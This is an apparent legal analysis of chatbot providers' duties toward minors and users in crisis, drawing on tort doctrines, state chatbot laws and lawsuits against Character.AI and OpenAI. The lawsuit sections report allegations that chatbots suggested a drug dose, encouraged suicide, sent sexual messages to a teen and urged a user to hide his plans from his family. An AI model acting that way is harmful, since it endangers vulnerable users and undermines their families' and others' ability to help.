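Dram shop law is one of several rules about what a person must do once he knows that someone is vulnerable. Another is negligent entrustment, the rule applied to the North Dakota crane, which covers people who hand a dangerous thing to someone unfit to use it. The Colorado Bar Association (2018) calls the supplier's knowledge that the person is unfit the crux of the claim. The rule also covers harm to the person who receives the thing, according to the Kansas case *Martell v Driscoll et al*, so a child injured by a car that an adult lent him could have a claim of his own.

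Because section 390 requires only reason to know, a provider that had stored "ninth grade" in a user's profile could be liable under this approach, while one with no information about her age would not be.

Negligent entrustment is the established model that best fits minors. Youth is itself a ground for liability, and it lasts, so a provider that learns a user's age can give her a different version of the service from then on. In entrustment cases, courts usually consider what the supplier knew when he handed over the item. A chat provider supplies its service again with every reply, so a plaintiff could argue that a remark the user made months after sign-up counts toward what the provider knew.

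Section 390 still fits AI chat services imperfectly. It concerns a "chattel", meaning a movable object, and a court might not accept that a conversation is one. A person who lends a car also loses control of it, whereas a provider controls every reply, which arguably makes the provider more responsible. The rule also varies between states, and South Carolina's highest court refused to adopt section 390 in *Gadson v. ECO Services*, according to *Elements Defined*.

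Negligent entrustment does not help a child whom the provider has not identified. Attractive nuisance, a rule about land, fits better. A landowner who knows that children are likely to trespass near a danger such as a swimming pool may have to take reasonable steps to keep them out, even if he has never met the child who gets in. Providers know that children use chatbots, so a similar rule would not depend on what they learned from any particular chat. But courts have generally confined the doctrine to physical hazards on land, and have rejected claims about animals and insects.

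### The therapist's duty and threats to other people

The therapist's duty comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but the hospital could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed. They detained him briefly but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

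The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once he "determines, or pursuant to the standards of his profession should determine" that a patient is seriously dangerous. That might mean warning the victim or telling the police. The duty arose from the relationship between therapist and patient. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her, although they had heard about the threat and held him in custody.

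Psychiatrists' organisations told the court that their members' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The judges replied that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of his profession, and that showing in hindsight that he judged wrongly does not prove negligence. They considered some unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save.

Justice Mosk agreed with the result in Tarasoff only because the therapists had actually predicted the killing. He rejected liability for what a therapist should have predicted, because he thought the profession's forecasts were too unreliable to support a standard. A "should have known" rule for chat services would have a similar problem, since providers have no professional body to say what a competent classifier would have caught.

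*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) proposes a narrow version of the duty for AI companies. The proposal was prompted by a mass shooting in Canada whose perpetrator had lost her ChatGPT account months earlier. Lior would focus on conversations that automatic systems have already flagged, and points out that AI companies owe their users less confidentiality than therapists owe their patients. The company might restrict the account or alert the police or an emergency contact. In one of Lior's examples, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son's suicide, and that the company never restricted it.

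Lior acknowledges that moderators are not trained to predict violence, that violent talk is common online, and that there is often no named victim to warn. A broad duty could also lead companies to put users under surveillance, or to stop monitoring so that they would know nothing. Lior expects courts to treat stopping as wilful blindness. That finding is likely if a company switches off a working system because of what it might find. It is less certain if the company never built one, since it may have taken no deliberate step to avoid the truth.

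The duty applies to threats to other people. Lior would extend it to self-harm, but California's courts have declined to. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a young woman who had died by suicide argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them. An appeals court held that *Tarasoff* did not require therapists to break a patient's confidence when she was a danger only to herself. In *Nally*, the young man, in hospital after a first attempt, had told two pastors that he would try again. The Supreme Court of California held that they had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The judges reasoned that foreseeing a suicide was not enough to create such a duty, and that imposing one might stifle all religious or unpaid counselling.

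### The pharmacist's duty and the user in crisis

Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin and related painkillers, and her Wal-Mart pharmacy had this on its computer. Her doctor prescribed a drug that people with her allergies should not take. The computer produced an alert, the pharmacist overrode it, and she had a severe reaction. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court recognised a "narrow duty to warn" in these circumstances. The pharmacy only had to tell her or telephone the doctor, using information it already had, and the judges considered that burden minimal. It did not have to investigate her medical history.

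A pharmacist's duty is the closest match to a reply-based rule, because it concerns one product for one customer. A pharmacist can refuse to dispense a dangerous drug and still serve the patient. For a chat service, the equivalent of the allergy record is what the user has already typed. The equivalent of the overridden alert is a classifier that flags a conversation as a likely crisis while the model goes on replying as before.

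In 1994 the Supreme Court of Indiana held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer returns much sooner than the prescribed dose allows. A chat service with a long memory can detect a similar pattern. In 2002 the highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that chose to give customers a list of side effects was responsible for leaving out a serious one.

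The Massachusetts reasoning is relevant to the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, in May 2025. He told ChatGPT which drug he had taken and asked about adding another drug. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and then suggested a dose. He died hours later, and his parents have sued OpenAI. Suggesting a dose after a warning can be worse than not answering, because it makes the danger seem manageable.

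However, a later Illinois appeals court read *Happel* as basing the pharmacist's duty on actual knowledge of the customer's allergies, of the conflict with the drug, and of the risk of injury or death, according to the National Law Review's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn*. The court refused to extend the duty to pharmacists who had simply filled a prescription as ordered, because that would put them between doctor and patient. Usually no doctor is involved in a chat, so that reason for limiting the duty is weaker for a chat service. But a pharmacist can look up which drugs conflict, and there is no comparable list of replies that are dangerous to a suicidal person. Any such list would include encouraging the person to die, but it might or might not include sympathetic agreement that their life is hard.

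The pharmacist's duty is still the best model for replies to a user in crisis. It does not settle when a provider must also contact someone, and that question is closer to the one schools and universities face.

The Massachusetts case concerned a 25-year-old doctoral student at MIT who killed himself in 2009. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that a university must act when it actually knows that a student attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before enrolling, or has stated plans or intentions to attempt it. General talk of suicidal thoughts is not enough. The judges cited a 2017 survey in which 10.3% of students had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, so a duty triggered by thoughts alone would cover about one student in ten.

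Staff without clinical training do not have to detect an intention that a student has not stated. Once the duty arises, the university must follow its suicide protocol or arrange clinical care, and if the student refuses care, it must tell the student's emergency contact. MIT owed this student no such duty because he had not told its staff of any plan and his earlier attempts were too long ago. The court also recognised that a parent may be the wrong person to call. In one survey it cited, a fifth of students with suicidal thoughts said problems with their parents had contributed to those thoughts.

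This is a sensible starting point for adult users, since it respects their privacy and depends on words that would appear in a transcript. But a university has a closer relationship with its students than a provider has with most users, and the court relied partly on that relationship and on the tuition students pay.

For a child in crisis, the Supreme Court of Maryland's *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991) is a better guide than the adult cases. Other pupils told counsellors at a junior high school that a girl had talked of killing herself. The counsellors asked her about it, she denied it, and they did not tell her father. After her death, the court held that school counsellors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide once they are "on notice" of a child's intent, and that her denial did not rule out the duty. Education Week (1994) reported that the court was the first to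 impose such a duty on school counsellors. A chat service would often have the child's own words instead of a classmate's report, but it would have nobody to call unless it had linked the child's account to a parent's.

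## What must a provider know under the chatbot laws already passed?

Courts decided case by case what schools and pharmacies must know, but legislatures have tried to settle the question for chat services in advance. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. The laws differ over what a provider must know before it owes a minor extra care, and most demand more than the federal law that online services have followed since 2000.

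### The federal test for children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It covers operators of services directed to children and any other operator that has "actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child". A general-purpose chat service would normally come under the actual-knowledge test.

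The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, has long advised that the operator of a general-audience service doesn't have to investigate its users' ages. If the operator asks, however, it must act on the answer. A date of birth showing that the user is 11 gives the operator actual knowledge, and her answer to a question about her grade can too. That advice suits a sign-up form, where someone at the company chose the question. A chatbot may ask a child's grade unprompted, to decide how difficult an explanation should be, and it is less clear whether her answer gives the company actual knowledge.

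COPPA also doesn't address most of the problem. It covers only children under 13, and the girl with the ninth-grade homework is probably 14. Because COPPA regulates the data a service collects, it sets no standard for the replies an 11-year-old receives.

### Which words trigger the state laws

Of the twelve state chatbot laws, those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve regulate the company that offers the chatbot to the public, regardless of who built the underlying model (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*).

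Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation, while California and several other states regulate only chatbots that can sustain a relationship. *Companion chatbots* (2026), a staff analysis of SB 300 for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that even the narrower definition can cover general-purpose services such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

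The table sorts the laws by what triggers their duties to minors.

| State | Trigger | Start |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Rhode Island | No heightened duties to minors | New York in force; Rhode Island 2027 |
| Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Washington | In most of them, the provider knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor | Hawaii in force; the rest 2027 |
| Colorado | Provider must estimate age by "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods | January 2027 |
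| Georgia | Provider must estimate age by "commercially reasonable" methods, if the risk of sexual content justifies it | 2027 |
| Connecticut | It is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" listed harms | 2027 |
| California, SB 243 | Operator "knows" that the user is a minor | In force, but SB 1119 deletes this test |
| California, SB 1119 | Operator must determine age or protect every user | Most duties July 2027 |

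Under the most common wording, a provider owes extra protections to anyone it "knows or has reason to know" is under age. If courts read that phrase as the Restatement does, the girl whose stored profile includes "ninth grade" would probably get those protections.

If her remark is in a long chat that no employee has read, the same words support two answers. Her lawyer could argue that the provider has the information because the text is on its servers. The provider could reply that finding the remark would require searching millions of conversations, and that "reason to know" does not impose a duty to search.

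MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes some of the laws slightly differently, as applying when operators "know or should reasonably believe" that a user is a minor. That phrase is more ambiguous, because a court could read it to mean "reason to know" or could ask what the operator would have believed after a reasonable check. As the Michigan press case showed, such differences in wording may matter little without a definition.

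MultiState also notes that some states apply their restrictions to all users so that nobody has to check ages. This avoids disputes over what a provider knew about a user's age, but it also subjects adults to restrictions designed for children.

### Colorado's duty to estimate age

Under Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, an operator must estimate its users' ages and must not wilfully disregard "clear and convincing information" that a user is a minor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed in August, explain how the state's lawyers would apply both requirements.

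Under the August draft, an operator can't rely solely on a user's stated age or accept a government ID as the only proof of age. It must test its method and show that the accuracy is in line with the rest of the industry. It must also reassess a user's age when new signs of it appear, including in the user's conversations, and it can't conclude from an inconclusive estimate that the user is an adult. What counts as commercially reasonable depends partly on the operator's size and finances, so a start-up could do less than OpenAI.

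The draft's approach to wilful disregard starts from the state's existing privacy rules. The Colorado Privacy Act protects the data of anyone a company "actually knows or willfully disregards" is a minor (National Law Review, *Colorado Publishes Proposed Amendments to Colorado Privacy Act Rules Regarding Minors*, 2025). Under the chatbot draft, the department would also consider factors such as whether the operator ignored a parent's complaint, used a sign-up form that automatically filled in an adult's date of birth, or failed to act on signs in text "processed by the LLM", the language model behind the chatbot. Those signs include a direct statement that the user is a minor, "recurring discussion of grade-level and high-school situations", and a user consistently describing dealings with a parent from the child's position.

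These factors in Colorado's draft bring its test of wilful disregard close to "should have known". Disregarding something normally implies having noticed it first, but the draft counts signs that only software has processed, which comes close to treating a company as knowing whatever is on its servers. The draft also counts an operator's failure to establish the user's age.

The statute still limits the department, because the information must be clear and convincing. One remark about ninth-grade homework is not a recurring discussion, but weeks of remarks by a user about her teachers, timetable and mother's rules would be hard to dismiss.

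The department issued a revised draft on 6 October that keeps the 1 January start date. It had not adopted final rules when it held a public hearing on 26 October, so the August wording may change. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the department promised to focus its early enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that the promise does not bind the attorney general and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. An operator that merely overlooked the signs of a user's age has not broken the law intentionally, so while the promise lasts, Colorado may in practice enforce something closer to actual knowledge.

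Business groups asked for more time to comply at the hearing, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports, while the privacy organisation EPIC and its allies asked for stronger rules. Some parents object to what the Act requires once an operator has identified a minor, which is "technically feasible measures" against sexual content and "reasonable measures" to prevent other harm. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they consider this wording weak and want a stronger law in 2027. The August draft partly addresses their concern. If an operator argued that a safeguard was not feasible, the department would consider what the rest of the industry does and whether the operator could have changed the service or withheld it.

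Georgia's duty to estimate age is narrower. Tobey and colleagues explain that it applies only where estimating age is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. A homework service with no such features might have no duty to estimate age, even if thousands of children use it.

### Connecticut and what the chatbot is capable of

Connecticut's test concerns the chatbot more than the user. A provider may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues describe the list of these interactions as broader than other states' lists. It includes offering mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions. Under this test, a provider can't defend itself by arguing that nobody noticed a minor was in distress.

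California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 1064, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but feared its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to "a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots.

His worry depends on how strictly courts read "capable of". A language model can generate a huge range of replies, and a determined tester can often get its safeguards to fail. If one such failure makes a harm foreseeable, hardly any provider could offer a companion chatbot to minors in Connecticut without risking liability. If a harm must be likely in ordinary use to be foreseeable, the test is closer to ordinary product safety law, and a provider could meet it with careful testing. New York's legislature also passed a bill in 2026 that builds on AB 1064's language, but the companion chatbot law in force there in September still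 had no heightened protections for minors.

### California from "knows" to protecting everyone

California first protected minors only when the operator actually knew their age status, but it has since reversed that test. SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, gives operators three duties towards "a user that the operator knows is a minor". The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires the operator to tell minors that they are interacting with AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

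In January 2026 SB 243's author, Senator Steve Padilla, proposed in SB 300 to replace "knows" with "actual knowledge". Assembly staff called this a clarification. The new wording would probably have made every age signal count as actual knowledge, though it appears to favour providers. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, operating systems and app stores must send apps a signal giving the user's age bracket from 2027: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. According to *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 300, the Act treats a developer that receives a signal as having actual knowledge of the bracket "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal". A company can therefore have actual knowledge in law even if nobody there knows anything about the user.

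The phrase "actual knowledge" confused even supporters of SB 300. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics praised the bill for "establishing a constructive knowledge standard", which would reach providers that lacked direct confirmation of a user's age. But apart from the special rule for signals, "actual knowledge" normally excludes constructive knowledge. SB 300 would have protected a girl who mentioned her homework on a device that sent no signal no better than SB 243 did.

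SB 300 would also have removed the words "reasonable measures", so an operator that failed to keep sexually explicit material from known minors would have broken the law regardless of its precautions. Industry groups objected that this came close to strict liability, or liability without fault. The Senate still passed the bill 38–0.

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, then deleted the paragraph that SB 300 would have amended. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the text, shows that the bill removes SB 243's three duties to known minors, including the word "knows". An operator must instead choose between two courses.

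The operator may determine each user's age, first through the age signals. If those don't establish it, the operator must rely on the kind of determination that California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds requires. From 2027, that law lets a company treat a user as an adult only if it has reasonably determined that she is not a minor, so failing to find out a user's age is no defence.

Alternatively, the operator may apply the protections for children to everyone. Some of these are default settings that only a parent can change. They turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and they limit a user to one hour per session and two hours a day. An operator that does this may not change those settings for a user "unless the operator has actual knowledge the user is not a child".

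This reverses the effect of not knowing a user's age. Under SB 243, an operator that knew nothing about the girl's age owed her none of the extra protections, so it had a reason not to find out. Under SB 1119's second course, an operator in the same position must leave the limits on, so she is protected even if her homework remark is ambiguous. The operator also may not lift the daily limit for an adult who wants to chat for three hours until it actually knows that he is an adult.

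Few providers are likely to accept a two-hour limit for adult customers, so most will probably choose to determine ages. Some uncertainty about knowledge then returns, because an age signal can be wrong. If the girl borrows a device that her father set up for himself, the signal will identify an adult. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, developers must treat the signal as the main indicator of age unless their own records contain clear and convincing information that the age is different. Her lawyers would have to argue that what she typed met that standard. SB 1119 contains no express safe harbour for an operator that relied on a mistaken signal.

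An operator that bars minors in its terms of service must still determine users' ages or protect everyone, and it must publish a description of how it does so.

### Penalties and a possible gap in early 2027

Knowledge still affects how much an operator pays. Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, even if nobody at the company realised children were at risk. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost as much as $50 million. The maximum rises to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation, such as when an operator knew of the risk and carried on.

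Families can also sue under SB 1119, but on narrower terms than under SB 243. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 per violation, even if the measurable loss is smaller. Under SB 1119, a child, or a parent acting for her, can recover actual damages and legal costs, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed punitive damages, but the final text doesn't mention them. Families can sue over failures in the protections themselves, such as the crisis protocol and the default settings, but not over a failure to determine age. A girl whom the operator mistook for an adult would therefore have to show that she missed one of those protections and was harmed as a result.

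The new rules' start dates appear to leave a gap. A California law normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs it. SB 1119 sets no other date for deleting SB 243's duties to known minors, but the new protections for children begin on 1 July 2027. On that reading, from January to June 2027 neither law would require an operator to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images or to remind a 14-year-old to take a break.

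The gap may be a drafting accident. TechNet, an industry group, complained that operators would face two overlapping sets of rules, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its separate analysis of SB 1119, suggested aligning them. Deleting the old duties removed the overlap six months too early. During the gap, the rules for all users, including the crisis protocol, still apply, and people can still bring ordinary negligence claims. A short amendment could delay the deletion until July.

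Colorado's penalties are smaller per violation. As of early 2026, the bill set fines of up to $1,000 per occurrence, The Colorado Sun reported.

### What triggers the duties to users in crisis

The crisis provisions are worded differently. All twelve states require a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and the protocol must refer them to help such as the 988 crisis line. Under SB 243, and still under SB 1119, the operator must send a referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". This duty depends on what the user wrote, so the operator can't defend itself by saying that nobody read the message.

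California's rule is less strict than it first appears. It forbids a chatbot to engage with users unless its operator "maintains a protocol", so an operator with a sound protocol can argue that it has complied even if its software misses one indirect message. If the software misses plain statements, a family would reply that the operator has not really maintained the protocol. The word "expresses" is also vague, since a user may write openly about wanting to die or only hint at it through a character in a story.

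The laws cover some kinds of crisis better than others. According to MultiState, Connecticut and Rhode Island add threats of harm to others, while Georgia and Washington add self-harm related to eating disorders. Several laws also cover severe emotional crises, but the standard wording may not cover a user with delusions who never mentions hurting himself.

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law requires providers to draw on "clinical best practices and expertise" when responding to a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Colorado's August draft would count signs as repeated if they recur across a user's conversations, and as severe if a scientifically validated method, such as a clinical questionnaire, indicates a heightened risk. An operator that treated each chat as the first would have trouble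 complying because it could not tell when signs recurred. The draft would also require operators to report what share of their crisis referrals went to users who were really at risk.

SB 1119 adds a stronger duty toward children that depends on the operator's own judgement. If the operator "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided that this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both.

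A June draft of the bill would have required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if the child's account showed a substantial risk of harm, so a court could have compared the operator's response with the child's messages. The final version depends instead on what the operator concluded. It resembles the *Tarasoff* rule for therapists but leaves out the part that covers what a therapist should have determined. An operator that never reaches a conclusion may never owe the stronger duty, which gives it a reason to set its threshold high. The separate duty to maintain a crisis protocol limits the benefit of doing so, and a court might hold that an operator "determines" a threat whenever its classifier's score crosses a cutoff the company has set.

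The last trigger in SB 1119 is actual knowledge that a child has died or seriously harmed herself as a result of her conversations with the chatbot. The operator must then notify a parent if practicable, keep the relevant records for at least three years, and not delete the account in the meantime, so the transcript should still exist if her family sues.

### Bills in Congress

Tobey and colleagues report that Congress was still considering several chatbot proposals in September 2026. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than any of the state laws. In its original form, it would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age with more than a ticked box or a typed date of birth. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. It would also create criminal penalties for companies that make a chatbot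 available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it may draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage suicide. Recklessness is harder to prove than "should have known" because it normally means knowingly taking a serious risk.

Lawmakers could borrow the Kids Online Safety Act's definition of knowledge for chatbot laws. In the version senators reintroduced in 2025, a platform knows that a user is a minor if it has actual knowledge or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". This is close to a "reason to know" standard, since a court could infer knowledge from facts the company had. The bill would not require platforms to verify ages or collect age data they don't already hold. But it mainly covers platforms where users post content for one another, so it would probably not cover a private chat service. A companion proposal, often called COPPA 2.0,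 would add the same test to COPPA and extend that law's protections to teenagers up to 16.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under Article 28 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms "accessible to minors" must take appropriate and proportionate measures to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. A platform can be accessible to minors because its terms admit them or because its provider is aware that some of its users are minors. This duty, the Act's main one toward minors, applies whether or not the platform knows a particular user's age.

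Article 28 depends on knowledge of the individual user only in its advertising rule, which bars platforms from showing a user ads based on profiling when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. To protect children's privacy, European law expressly does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out. California's SB 1119 does nearly the opposite by requiring operators to either gather evidence of age or restrict everyone.

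The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 is closer to California's law. Its children's duties apply to services that children are likely to access, and each provider must assess whether its service is one of them. A provider may conclude that children can't access the service only if it uses age verification or age estimation that normally keeps them out. If children can get in, the duties apply when a significant number of them use the service or when it is of a kind likely to attract them.

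Neither law clearly covers all chatbots. The EU's platform rules cover services that spread users' content to the public. The British Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, mainly covers search services and services where users can encounter one another's content. A service where people publish chatbot characters for others to use could come under either law, but a chatbot that talks privately with one teenager, as in most of the American cases, might not be covered by either.

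## What have lawsuits shown about what providers knew?

The state chatbot laws are too new to have produced much case law on knowledge, so the best evidence of what providers knew about particular users comes from families' lawsuits, most of them under negligence and product liability law. Little of this evidence is established fact. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a provider sometimes admits a point in court or on its website, but only a judge or jury can make a finding after weighing the evidence. The three best-known cases, over the deaths of Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin, have produced no finding about what the provider knew.

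### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing her, describes this as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

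Garcia alleges that Sewell mentioned his age and suicidal thoughts in his chats, and that characters sent him sexual messages and kept bringing the conversation back to suicide. His last messages did not mention death. He asked a character he believed he loved what would happen if he came home to her right then, and the reply encouraged him. Someone who had read the earlier chats might have understood what he meant, but his words could also have been ordinary role-play.

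Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that the platform had no mechanism for protecting her son, Sewell, or notifying an adult. Her lawyers therefore argued that the defendants "knew, or in the exercise of reasonable care should have known" how the chatbot would behave, as Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports. Garcia can prove this claim about the product's dangers without showing that anyone at the company knew who Sewell was.

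Some of Garcia's evidence predates the company. She alleges that Google, where the founders used to work, refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot of theirs, citing its safety and fairness policies. She also alleges that Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text. One founder, Noam Shazeer, said in a 2025 court filing that he saw an opportunity in entertainment and that Google's safety policies played no part in his leaving. The app was rated 12 and over until the summer of 2024, so the company can hardly argue that it did not expect children.

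Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that free-speech law protects its chats and that the chatbot had explicitly discouraged Sewell from suicide, according to Insurance Journal's *Teen’s Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025). The second argument does not contradict Garcia's account, because a chatbot can discourage suicide in one reply and encourage it in a later one.

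In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a court must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) contains no findings about what happened. The judge reasoned that the defendants created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it, and cited Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew of the app's dangers. This reasoning did not depend on whether anyone knew about Sewell.

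One of Garcia's surviving claims relied on a Florida criminal statute with wording close to "knew or should have known." The statute prohibits simulating sexual acts online for a viewer whom the defendant "knows or should know or has reason to believe" is under 16. The two sides disputed whether the chats amounted to simulated sexual activity, and the judge let the claim continue because neither had argued the point properly. The order did not say what Character.AI should have known about Sewell's age.

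In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman warns that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope. Garcia's claims never reached a jury because Character.AI settled her case and several others in January 2026.

### Adam Raine and the flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint* from their lawyers, Edelson PC, describes in unusual detail what OpenAI's software allegedly recorded about him.

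The family alleges that in late 2024 Adam told ChatGPT he found it calming to know he could end his life. He went on to discuss suicide often and uploaded photographs of his injuries. OpenAI's moderation software gave each message and image a probability score for categories such as self-harm. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also stored that he was 16 and that he called the service his "primary lifeline".

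The family says the replies made things worse. ChatGPT told him he did not owe his parents survival and offered to help him write them a note. When he wanted his family to find a sign of what he intended, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. The company's software never ended a conversation, although it regularly refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

If these allegations are true, OpenAI had reason to know that Adam was a minor, because a record that a user is 16 is much clearer than a profile that mentions ninth grade. What it knew about his crisis depends partly on when the software scored his chats. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam in real time, and scores stored at the time would show that the company had the warning in its own records. But if the lawyers obtained some of the figures by running OpenAI's tool on his chats afterwards, those figures would show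 only what the company could have found out, which is evidence for "should have known". The complaint mixes the two kinds of evidence. The family also argues that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the pattern, which implies that OpenAI did not run one.

Software can also miss the most important message. According to the complaint, the last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although hundreds of earlier messages made its meaning obvious. OpenAI could argue that the zero score shows it did not know. Under a "should have known" test, the family could reply that a reasonable provider would have judged the photograph together with the earlier messages.

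The family also relies on changes to OpenAI's written instructions for ChatGPT. They allege that until May 2024 the model was told to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that OpenAI then told it to let users feel heard and never to quit the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead. These changes would show that the company had thought about users in crisis as a group. They are weaker evidence that the company was careless, because a refusal can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to.

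### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denied the family's claims in November 2025. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists its defences, including lack of causation, misuse and comparative fault (a rule that reduces damages by the injured person's share of the blame). The company says ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also says its terms of use prohibit questions about self-harm and require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of blaming Adam for using the chatbot in the way it was programmed to act.

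The figure of 100 prompts may help OpenAI on causation, but it weakens any argument that the company did not know Adam was in crisis. If ChatGPT advised him to contact a crisis line that often, OpenAI's software was repeatedly responding to signs of crisis while continuing the conversation, which makes it hard for the company to claim that it never noticed. OpenAI could still argue that the model's replies are not the company's knowledge, since employees may never have read them.

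The terms of use have a similar weakness. If the company had stored Adam's age as 16, it had information that the parental consent clause applied to him, and the family can ask why it did not check for consent.

Outside court, OpenAI has admitted that there were moments when "our systems did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The admission concerned the service in general, and OpenAI did not concede that it had failed Adam.

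### Zane Shamblin and the adult user

The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had studied at Texas A&M University, sued OpenAI on 6 November 2025, four months after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). They say he spent his last four hours in his car, chatting with ChatGPT. The Express Tribune's *Seven lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of triggering suicidal thoughts and delusions* (2025) reports allegations that he described his plan as he carried it out, and that ChatGPT's replies reinforced his despair and told him he was not rushing.

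Because Shamblin was an adult, the case depends on what OpenAI knew about his crisis. If his parents' account is right, he stated his plan so clearly that a Massachusetts university would have had to act on it if one of its staff had heard it. OpenAI's best argument about knowledge would probably be that no employee read the messages in time. A court that rejected this argument would in effect hold that a provider can know what only its software has processed. Four hours was also long enough for an automatic alert to reach a human reviewer, if OpenAI had built such an alert.

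Tech Justice Law says the Shamblins are the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, committed manslaughter. Manslaughter usually requires far worse conduct than ordinary carelessness, so the allegation needs stronger proof of what the company knew than a negligence claim does.

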